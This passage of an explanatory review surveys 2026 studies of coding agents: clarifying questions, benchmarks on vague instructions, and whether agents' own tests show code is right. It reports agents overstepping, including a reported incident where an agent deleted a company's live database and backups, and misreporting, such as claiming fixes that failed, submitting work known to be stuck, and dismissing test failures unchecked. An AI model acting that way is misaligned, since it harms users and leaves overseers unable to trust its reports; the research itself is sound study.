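*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of real coding sessions, first released in April 2026. By September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 public code projects. The users had all installed a session-recording tool from a company called Entire and chosen to make their recordings public.

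Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. Many turns gave it little to ask about, since 18% of prompts were requests to explain existing code and 13% dealt with routine version control. But even when users asked for code, agents stopped to ask a question in only 6.8% of turns.

Users stepped in far more often. They interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and after about another 46% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The 46% is approximate because a language model classified the replies, and its labels for pushback matched human labels 79% of the time. It also includes turns where users had changed their minds, so it isn't a count of decisions the agent made without saying so.

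Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that users typically find errors only when they inspect the output. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. The conclusion about uncertainty is based on how rarely agents ask questions, so it doesn't account for doubts that an agent mentions without stopping to ask.

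Users often stepped in when they saw a plan. Agents presented a finished plan in only 0.1% of their tool calls, but this was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Many people evidently object to an agent's decisions if they see them early enough. In an overnight run, the agent would already have built on the plan by the time anyone read it.

The sample is limited to early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. It leaves out sessions whose work the user abandoned completely, so it may be missing the worst failures. Nearly all of Claude Code's turns were short, as in Anthropic's own data. In long autonomous runs, users have far fewer chances to catch a bad choice than these developers had.

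### When agents guess on live systems

Some of an agent's guesses do damage before anyone can read its summary. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that made software car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the system when it deleted the company's real database and its backups.

Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, measures how often agents overstep when an instruction is harmless but vague. It has 69 kinds of task from running software day to day, such as deleting old files or undoing a release. Each task comes in 32 wordings, for 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared live system. In the bookshop, the instruction might range from "delete the code SPRING24" to "clean up the old one". Everything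 else stays the same. A program then checks what the agent changed.

The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, with approvals switched off. The agents overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, either by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. In many runs they didn't act, so they overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs.

Unclear targets did the most harm. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named a unique target, compared with only 8.6% when the description was vaguest. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and went ahead.

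Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became less clear, probably because they could see the possible targets and ask which one the user meant, whereas a warning about high stakes doesn't give them a specific question to ask.

How often agents asked depended on both the model and the harness. In the same harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but 10.5% in another. Developers can therefore change how often agents guess silently, whatever part training plays in it.

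The rates may not apply to the best current agents, since Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models. Only one action per task counts as safe, so the benchmark may occasionally penalise a defensible alternative. Choosing which file to delete isn't quite the same as choosing how discounts work, though in both cases the agent fills a gap the user didn't know about.

### The case for staying silent

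Most silent choices do no harm. The assumptions in Wu's sample were mostly routine: 86% of tasks involved choices about checking input and 81% about handling errors, but only 3% about security. Agents can also fill in many missing details themselves. When Pu and colleagues deleted details from real software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 79% of the altered versions in at least one of three attempts, compared with 96% of the originals. Letting it ask questions didn't raise the 79% figure.

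People also make choices without saying so. Richter and Papadakis list committing to a single interpretation as one of the normal ways developers deal with an unclear task. Mitsui adds that even when someone settles a question, the answer may end up in a chat log or go unrecorded. A freelancer who built the discount codes wouldn't give the owner a list of every choice either.

A full list of choices could also hide the ones that matter. In Mitsui's tests, a model that reviewed the finished code, its tests and the requirement named a known gap in only 4 of 30 reviews. When Mitsui asked for ambiguities in the requirement alone, the model found the gap every time, but it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of all points concerned that gap. People stop reading when they see too many requests. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93%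 of permission prompts.

These are good arguments against reporting everything, though each has a weakness. The freelancer shares more of the owner's background than an agent does and can explain the choices a week later. Mitsui's 17.3% makes the lists look noisier than they were, because it counts only points about the one gap the experiment planted, and other points may have mattered too. A short note in a closing summary is also much less disruptive than a question that stops the run.

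The main reason to want some flags is that serious problems may be hard to spot without them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents depart from what people expect. The failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are impressions rather than measured detection rates, but they give little reason to expect that users will catch the important cases themselves.

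### Which decisions deserve a flag

A good test for which choices to flag should leave the owner with only a few lines to read. The first step is to drop the implementation details. One way to find them is Mitsui's method of building two versions of the program that differ in a single choice and looking for an input that gives different results. If there is no such input, the choice is an implementation detail. For the choice about combining codes, an order with two codes would give different results. The name the agent gave a database column doesn't change the result of any order, so that choice needs no flag.

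Pu and colleagues offer a way to rank the rest. They score each missing detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and for how easily an agent could guess it, and then calculate:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In their work, a detail is critical if the agent would fail the task without it. For product decisions, it makes more sense to score how much the choice could harm users or the shop and how hard it would be to reverse. The scores below are only illustrative.

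| Decision | Harm and cost of reversal | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether codes combine | 1: the shop may lose money on many orders | 0: nothing in the project settles it | 1 |
| What a refund returns | 1: the shop can't easily reclaim money | 0.5: refunds have always matched the price paid | 0.5 |
| Time zone of the expiry date | 0.5: some customers miss a discount, which the shop can still honour | 0.5: most customers live in one country | 0.25 |
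| Whether "spring10" works like "SPRING10" | 0.5: some customers have to retype the code | 1: shops usually accept both | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the owner would read about combined codes and refunds.

Reversing a decision can be harder than changing the code back. The agent can change a discount rule in minutes, but the shop can't easily change orders that customers have already paid for. How far a mistake spreads also matters. In UnderSpecBench, agents did more than the task required in at most 38% of runs when the task changed a single object, but in 60 to 77% when it changed something that other parts of a live system depended on.

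The formula is flawed because it gives a score of zero to any decision that seems completely guessable, however much damage a wrong guess would do. Irreversible steps, such as deleting customer data, should therefore get a flag regardless of the score. The findings of Mittal and colleagues suggest giving mistakes that nobody is likely to report, such as too large a refund, higher priority than mistakes that customers will complain about, such as an overcharge.

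An agent may be unreliable at scoring its own choices. A model that gives the same reading every time may well rate its own guess as obvious, and the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly reacted to the possible damage. A safer rule is to count a choice as guessable only if the agent can point to a sentence in the specification or to something the shop already does. The owner can check that evidence without reading the code.

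## Do agents notice missing requirements and ask about them?

The bookshop's owner could have decided in ten seconds whether customers may combine discount codes, if the agent had asked. The agent would have had to notice that the request didn't say, ask a question specific enough to settle it, and follow the answer. A general question like "Is there anything else I should know about the codes?" wouldn't have helped, because the owner would probably have said no.

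An agent can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another. In a test of search agents that The Decoder reported in July 2026, Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of the questions it did ask led to progress. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that even models that know how many facts a logic problem lacks often can't identify which ones. In the real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, agents stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, but that figure alone doesn't show which ability the agents lack.

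### What answers are worth

*Ambig-SWE* tests the three abilities separately. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had judged every issue clear enough to solve. GPT-4o then summarized each issue, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out the details an agent would need to solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words.

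The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they got the full issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the second, they got only the summary and couldn't ask questions. In the third, they got the summary and could question a user simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated user had the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change. It could answer only from these, and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

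In the third condition, the researchers required the models to ask questions, because they hardly ever did so otherwise. This part of the study therefore measures how much agents gain from answers, not whether they notice that they need them. All six models solved more tasks when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, with gains of up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, solving 89% as many tasks as it did with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B solved only 54% as many.

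Agents that asked more questions didn't necessarily learn more. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they gained about the same amount of new information by the researchers' measure. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Llama asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned the least.

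Qwen 3 Coder also made poor use of some answers. The logs show it asking which file to change, getting the answer, and then searching the code for the file anyway. It solved 52% of the tasks where it had asked for file locations and 55% of the others. It may have asked about files mainly on harder tasks, so the difference doesn't prove much.

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

To test whether agents notice missing requirements, the researchers gave each agent either the full issue or the summary at random and let it ask questions. The instructions ranged from neutral (ask if anything is unclear) to strong (success depends on having every detail). The table shows how often each model failed to ask questions when given the summary and how often it asked them when given the full issue.

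| Model | Summaries missed, neutral | Full issues questioned, neutral | Summaries missed, strong | Full issues questioned, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

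Stronger instructions improved Claude Sonnet 4 on both counts, but they mostly made Llama ask about everything and made Deepseek-v2 ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The test should have been easy, since the summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the originals. But it counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that discovered the missing information later got no credit.

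### A second agent that watches for gaps

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested whether a second agent could notice gaps that a coding agent misses. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 500 issues, with details removed. The main agent read and edited the code, while the second agent followed its progress and looked for missing information.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
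| Stripped issue, no questions | 54.8% |
| Stripped issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Stripped issue, two agents | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% |

The two-agent system came within five tasks of the result with full instructions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for Codex users, reports that the system asked questions on 344 tasks and none on the other 156. It was good at recognising when it didn't need to ask, as it solved 76.9% of those 156 tasks, almost the same as the 77.6% that the agent solved when it couldn't ask. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the tasks where it asked, and the figures imply that its success rate on them rose from about 44% to 66%.

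Pu and colleagues found no such gain with the same model, but their measure allowed it three guesses, which probably hides some of the benefit of asking.

### Do better programmers ask better questions?

Agents don't seem to notice missing requirements or ask about them. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 419 short programming problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each problem, leaving gaps like the one in "Output the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For each deleted detail, they wrote the question that would recover it.

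When given the complete problems, GPT-5 wrote correct programs most often (52.5%), compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 48.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their questions differed more in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards asking about the missing details early, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.30, GPT-5 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.12. The problems required 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, many of them irrelevant.

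When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, its success on complete problems rose to 50.0%, but its question score stayed at 0.12. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model after it has committed to an interpretation. Problems with two missing details were even harder, and no model asked about both details more than 8% of the time.

The same group later tested newer models on these problems in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5 asked about only 15% of the missing details, although 59% of its questions were about one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 32% of the missing details. The model that asked about fewer of them again wrote correct programs more often, with 62.5% correct for GPT-5.5 and 56.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

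This study also tried the two-agent method from *Ask or Assume?*, with much weaker results than in that paper. With it, GPT-5.5 asked about 20% of the missing details, and its share of correct programs rose to 63.7%, while Gemini's fell slightly. The method may suit larger projects better, because a second agent has little to watch on a problem that fits on one page.

Fang and colleagues' method generates many candidate questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With it, GPT-5.5 asked about 37% of the missing details, more than twice as many as before, but the share of its programs that were correct rose by only about two percentage points. GPT-5.5 may often guess the missing details without asking, or it may have seen the original problems in training, since they are public. Either is probably a better explanation for the small gain than poor use of the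 answers, because models in the earlier study that received every missing answer did nearly as well as with the complete problem.

For the bookshop, this means a model's coding scores are little help in predicting whether it will ask how refunds work. They also aren't evidence that asking more questions would have changed the program much.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studies naturally occurring gaps in requirements, using 163 unedited issues from 31 Python and Java projects. Language models drafted a list of each issue's unstated requirements from the developers' discussion, final code and tests, and two of the researchers checked the lists. The average issue had 4.5 unstated requirements.

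In one example, a user reported that importing a tab-separated file removed spaces it should have kept. The unstated requirement was that comma-separated imports must continue to work as before. A programmer on the project might take this for granted, but an agent could easily break comma-separated imports when fixing the shared import code.

Zhou and colleagues paired three harnesses with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best pairing solved 49.7%. Depending on the pairing, 24.5 to 46.0% of all runs failed mainly because the agent missed a requirement. This was the most common cause of failure for most pairings, ahead of mistakes in planning or coding.

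These percentages may overstate the problem. A language model assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so a run with both a missed requirement and a coding error counted as a requirement failure. Its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled cases. Some implementation details, such as code structure or naming, were also counted as requirements, and the agents were weaker on these than on the purpose and scope of a change.

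The rate of missed requirements also varied by harness. Codex and Claude Code solved about the same share of tasks when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. The agents had nobody to ask, so the study tested how well they infer unstated requirements from a project, but not whether they would have asked about those they failed to infer.

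### Gaps that appear during the work

In a long run, an agent may not find a gap in its instructions until hours after it has read them. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, used 300 tasks with such gaps, half of them changes to existing software and half database queries. Each task had three to five pieces of information that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory, most of which emerged only as the agent explored. The agents could ask a simulated human questions at any time.

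With all the information, the four models solved between 67 and 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing details, they solved between 1 and 9%, and they asked about only 24 to 36% of the gaps. The second set of success rates is low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without help.

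Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a gap in the requirements but didn't act on it. In 45% of the database runs where its work didn't match what the task required, its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted the work anyway. It had nobody to ask in those runs, but the share fell by only five percentage points when it had someone to ask.

Training can improve how agents ask about missing requirements. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed missing information and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about software. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes similar training that takes account of whether the user could answer. Instructing agents to ask takes fewer resources than training but is less reliable. Scale Labs found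 that repeated reminders to ask helped somewhat, but instructions that worked well in one harness could make agents worse in another.

### Deleted details and obliging users

Most of these experiments remove details from written requests, but real users leave out different things. *Ambig-SWE* compared its summaries with real issues that reviewers had judged unclear as written, and found that the real issues contained more error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem. Agents should therefore notice an incomplete summary more easily than one missing rule in a detailed request. The summaries probably also exaggerate how much asking helps, because they leave more to ask about.

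Memorisation can make asking questions look less useful than it is. Elfeki and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems. This may be one reason why Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of issues after GPT-4o had removed their details. An agent that remembers the solution gains less from asking, so the benefit for new software could be larger than the 14.6 points that *Ask or Assume?* reports.

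The simulated users are harder to defend, because they reply at once, never get annoyed and usually know the answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, the user could even name the files to change, which the bookshop's owner couldn't do. A deleted detail also always has a correct answer, whereas the owner may never have thought about combining discount codes. Asking could then be more valuable, because it would prompt the owner to decide, but the decision might take a day and a call to the accountant.

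The results are also becoming dated. Developers have since replaced all the models in *Ambig-SWE* and *ClarifyCodeBench*, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models in *HIL-BENCH* and *CONTRA* are newer but also have successors. *SWE-RPG* tested the agents closest to current ones, but it didn't let them ask questions.

### Do questions defeat the purpose?

People start overnight runs so they don't have to watch the agent. If it stops at 1 a.m. to ask about time zones and the user wakes at seven, the run loses six hours. A wrong guess might take ten minutes to fix in the morning. For small, reversible choices like this one, guessing and reporting the guess is better than stopping to ask.

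At least some agents ask a modest number of questions. In *Ask or Assume?*, the two-agent system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 3.06 questions on tasks where it asked any, or about two per task overall. With Kimi K2.6, the system solved exactly as many tasks but asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions per task, so most of the extra questions were presumably unnecessary.

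With Sonnet, the system asked about 1,050 questions in total and solved 73 more tasks than the agent that couldn't ask, which is around 14 questions for each extra success. If each answer takes two minutes, the user spends about half an hour per extra success. That is worthwhile if the alternative is finding and repairing a faulty feature, but less so for a small fix. The two minutes are a guess, because these experiments used simulated users and didn't measure anyone's time. The estimate also leaves out the disruption to the user's train of thought.

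Timing is the bigger difficulty. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, the two-agent system asked 42% of its questions early in a task and 43% in the middle. On a task that takes a few minutes, the user can stay to answer both. In an eight-hour overnight run, the user will probably be asleep when the mid-task questions arrive.

An agent can't work out everything it needs to ask from the request alone. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the descriptions of the database tasks, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. If the agent has to ask all its questions before the owner goes to bed, it would make more sense to let it read the project first. This would still miss gaps that appear only once the code runs. In Zitnik Lab's logic problems, models did better when they spread the same number of questions over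 several turns instead of asking them all at once, because one answer can change what they need to ask next.

Agents can also interrupt less by remembering earlier answers. If the owner said in March that all dates follow Paris time, an agent shouldn't need to ask again in November. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* introduces a benchmark for this, CAPA, and tests 12 models with and without the same user's earlier sessions. It measures whether the first attempt works and how many turns the job takes. The paper also proposes a filter for the user's history, which makes sense because an old answer can be wrong for a new task. For example, the owner may have wanted refunds within 14 days for books but not for gift vouchers.

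Memory helps most with recurring preferences, such as time zones, formats and the tone of error messages. If a shop has never had discount codes, an agent can't use memory to work out whether customers can combine them. New features raise many such questions, so even an agent that perfectly remembered the owner's answers would still have to notice which questions the owner hasn't answered.

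## Can an agent's own tests show that its code is right?

When the bookshop's agent finishes the discount code feature, it reports that all tests pass. It wrote the tests for that feature itself, so the owner needs to know how much to trust the report.

### The test oracle problem

A test needs an input and a *test oracle*, which is a way to decide whether the output is correct. The oracle is usually an expected value, which the computer can't work out. Someone has to know how the software should behave, and the difficulty of finding a reliable source for that knowledge is called the *test oracle problem*.

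For the discount codes, the right answer depends on a product decision. Take an order of €100 before tax, a tax of 20% and a code worth €10:

- If the code applies before tax, the customer pays (100 − 10) × 1.2 = €108.
- If it applies after tax, the customer pays 100 × 1.2 − 10 = €110.

The owner wants the first rule but didn't say so, and the agent assumes the second. It writes code that charges €110 and a test that checks for €110. The test passes every time, even though the shop is overcharging customers by €2.

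With a code for 10% off, both rules give €108, so a test that used only percentage codes would pass whichever rule the agent had built. A test can settle the question only if it uses an input for which the two rules give different totals and an expected value from someone who knows which rule the shop wants.

### How much a pass should reassure you

Suppose a share q of an agent's features are wrong, meaning that they don't do what the owner wants. Wrong code passes the tests with probability r, and right code passes with probability s. The features that pass are then a mixture of wrong ones (qr of the total) and right ones ((1 − q)s of the total), so the chance that a feature is wrong although its tests pass is:

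P(wrong | pass) = qr / (qr + (1 − q)s)

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 features and 200 of them are wrong. Suppose also that 95% of the right ones pass their tests, and the rest fail because of faulty tests. If the agent wrote the tests too, 90% of the wrong features might pass. Then 180 wrong features and 760 right ones would pass, so 19% of the passing features would be wrong. If someone with an independent understanding of the requirements wrote the tests, the pass rate for wrong features might be only 20%. Then 40 wrong features would pass along with the 760 right ones, so 5% of the passing features would be wrong.

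These inputs are invented, but the formula shows which comparison to make in real data. A pass is informative only if wrong code passes less often than right code. When r equals s, the formula returns q, and the owner has learned nothing from the tests. In the same-author example, a pass lowers the estimated risk that the code is wrong from 20% to 19%.

### Slips and misread requirements

An agent's own tests are good at catching slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent meant. If the agent plans to subtract €10 from an after-tax total of €120 but types a plus sign, the program charges €130. A test based on the same plan checks for €110 and fails, and the agent can correct the sign.

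When an agent misreads a requirement, its code and its tests share the mistake, so the tests pass. The same happens when the request leaves a rule open and the agent guesses wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) formally describes a builder that forms one interpretation of the specification, derives both the program and the tests from it, and keeps revising until the tests pass. A pass then shows that the program matches the interpretation, but not that the interpretation is correct.

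*TDD-Agent* (2026) studies an agent that generates tests and refines its code against them. In most of the failures the paper analyses, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden tests.

Self-written tests may therefore become less informative as models improve. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 features contain a slip and another 100 a misreading of the request. The tests catch 80% of the slips and none of the misreadings, and 95% of correct features pass. Overall, 20% of features are wrong, compared with 14% of those that pass. Now suppose a better model makes only 20 slips but misreads just as often. It gets 12% of features wrong, and 11% of those that pass. The code is better, but a pass now lowers the chance that a feature is wrong by only about one percentage point, compared with about six before. This assumes that slips decline faster than misreadings as models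 improve, which is at least plausible because the better programmers in Fang and colleagues' experiments didn't ask better questions.

### Tests that copy the code's faults

A model can also take a test's expected value from the code instead of the requirement, and the test then passes even if the code is wrong. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) gives a small example in which a function for adding two numbers mistakenly added 1 to the result. GitHub Copilot, given only the code, wrote a test that expected 1 + 2 to equal 4.

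The main experiment used 287 faulty programs written by students on an introductory Python course. Two of the three test generators, CoverAgent and CoverUp, ran new tests on the existing program and discarded or reworked those that failed. This filter is reasonable for correct programs, but on faulty ones it removes the tests that expose the fault. CoverAgent discarded 470 such tests. Of the test suites (sets of tests) that CoverAgent kept, 60% passed on the faulty program and failed on a correct one. The share was 68% for CoverUp, though it produced a suite for only 91 programs. The third generator, Copilot, didn't run its tests at that time, and only 4% of its suites had this problem.

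The tools are old, but an agent does the same thing whenever it changes a failing test's expected value to match the program's output.

Newer experiments measure how much a faulty program influences the tests even without such a filter. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write short Python programs and kept those with faults that were fairly hard to find. The same model then wrote tests for each program. Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

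Tests based on both the description and the code detected only about two percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone, so the models apparently relied on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their tests afterwards didn't remove the effect either.

Even at the better figure, three-quarters of the faults went undetected. In a fresh conversation, the model no longer sees the faulty code, but it reads the same description and probably misunderstands it in many of the same ways, so it isn't an independent author like the one in the 5% example.

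In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write tests for 318 methods (functions) from large Java projects, each in a version with a real bug and a corrected version. Of the tests written from the faulty version, 3.8% asserted the faulty behaviour, compared with 0.5% of those written from the corrected version. Tests written from the faulty version also exposed the bug less often (3.0%, compared with 8.5%).

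Missing tests seem to be a bigger problem than incorrect ones. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the corrected code, so they were valid but checked something other than the bug. Most of the passing tests in a report on faulty code may therefore be correct and still not reveal the fault.

A partial remedy was to have the model describe what the method was supposed to do, then write tests from that description alone. On average, this raised the number of methods whose bug the tests exposed from 45 to 73. When the model had both the description and the code, the number rose only to 52. The models date from 2025, and even the best result left more than three-quarters of the bugs undetected, but the effect was in the same direction as in the Python experiment.

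### Debugging against self-written tests

A wrong test can also lead an agent to break correct code. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), four models each wrote a program and ten tests from a problem description, ran the tests, and revised the program when a test failed.

The results for GPT-4o on 164 short problems give real values for the formula. Its first attempt was right on 144 problems, and 89 of those programs passed all the tests it wrote, so s was 0.62. Of the 20 wrong programs, four passed, so r was 0.2. A pass lowered the chance of an error from 12% to about 4%, much better than in the same-author example. The problem descriptions were short and fairly clear, and the model wrote the tests from them without deriving the expected answers from its code. But r is a rough estimate because only 20 programs were wrong.

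Fifty-five correct programs also failed the tests. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected values were right, but only 59% of its test suites had no mistakes. When a program failed a test, the model had to decide which of the two was wrong, and models often decided incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on these problems fell from 89.0% to 79.3% after two rounds of revision with detailed feedback from its own tests. The same procedure with the benchmark's correct tests raised the rate from 89.0% to 94.5%.

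Self-written tests did help on some harder problems. GPT-4o solved 33% of medium-difficulty competition problems at first and 41% after one round in which it was told only that its program had failed. When most first attempts are wrong, a failed test is more likely to point to a real fault in the code, even if the test isn't very good. These models are long out of date, but when a test fails, current agents still have to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

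### What a green result means for current agents

The best recent evidence comes from *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 features from real projects. Each feature grew over two to ten stages. At each stage, the agents received a written specification and built on their own earlier code. Tests hidden from the agents decided whether the stage worked.

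Agents ended 74% of the stages with their own tests passing. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' own tests passed about 77% of the time when the code was right and about 70% of the time when it was wrong.

An agent's own test results barely predicted the hidden test results, even when stages were grouped by whether the previous stage had worked. The weak link is therefore not just the result of mixing easy and hard stages. After a stage that had worked, 70% of all next stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 71% of those that ended with the agent's own tests passing. After a failed stage, the figures were 23% and 25%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, stages passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time when its own tests passed at the end and 68.1% when they failed.

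These numbers don't count the faults that the tests helped fix earlier. An agent runs its tests many times during a stage and repairs what they reveal, so the final result covers only the faults that remain. The tests may have caught dozens of mistakes before then. But the owner sees only the final result, which by that point no longer separates good work from bad.

Many of the remaining faults concerned requirements that the agents could have read. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages that didn't immediately follow a failed stage. In each, the agent's checks addressed every stated requirement and its tests passed, but the hidden tests didn't. In 34 cases, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. In 12 more, that expectation followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing project. Clearer requests would help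 with open questions such as the tax rule, but an agent can also put the wrong expected value in a test when the specification states the right one.

Agents usually dismissed test failures without checking whether the starting code failed too. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with failing tests, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed beforehand. It had run the same test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45% of the stages that ended with failing tests passed the hidden tests.

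A stage failed if any one of the hidden tests failed, and in 18% of the failed stages the hidden tests didn't compile, often because a function had the wrong name or form. A user might forgive some of these faults. Still, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reached a similar conclusion with other projects. They gave ten agents series of 20 requests from 140 Python projects and found that the agents relied on their own tests when deciding to submit work, but that these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

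In that study, the agents often could have done better if they had known that something was wrong. When the researchers told them after each failed request only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, the average share of series that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%. That message was based on tests that the agent hadn't written.

### Does writing tests help agents solve tasks?

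If agents' own tests catch many of their mistakes as they work, agents that write more tests should solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 5,000 runs by six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified.

How often a model wrote tests had little to do with how many tasks it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files on 84% of tasks and solved 74%. GPT-5.2 created them on 2% and solved 72%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 98% and solved 63%. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the tests, because the models differ in many other ways.

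The researchers therefore changed the instructions. They told two models to write new test files and two others not to, and compared each model's results with its earlier runs on the same tasks.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as intended | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93% | 359 | 359 | +9% |
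| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37% | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68% | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 75% | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The clearest effect was on resource use, with Kimi reading about half as much text per task when it wrote no new tests.

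The tests may still have helped. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer tasks, and the confidence interval for Kimi includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The models could still run the project's existing tests and try things out on the command line, so the experiment measured only the value of new test files. Each model had only one run per task under each instruction, and some runs used slightly different versions of the harness. The issues came from established projects with many human-written tests. Tests written by the agent might matter more in a new project that has few.

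Another possible explanation for the small effect is that many of the files contained few actual checks. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5's test files had an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five *assertions*, which make a test fail if a condition doesn't hold. Printing a value is a good way for an agent to find out what a program does, but the only oracle is the agent's own judgment when it reads the output.

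### Test files without a real check

Similar test files end up in pull requests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) analysed 86,156 sets of changes to test files from pull requests by five coding agents. It classed a check as strong if, for example, it compared a result with an expected value or confirmed that the right error appeared. Weak checks included those that confirmed only that a result existed. In 80% of the changes, the checks were weak or there were none at all.

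That headline figure exaggerates the problem, because an edited test file may contain good assertions outside the changed lines. Among newly created files, which the researchers could see in full, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025 and Codex contributed 65% of the pull requests, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents.

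The study is also limited because its classifier recorded only whether a test compared values, not whether the expected value was right. It would count the bookshop's test for €110 as strong, even though that amount is wrong. Adding missing checks to a test can still leave it with a wrong expected value.

### Why code coverage says little about the oracle

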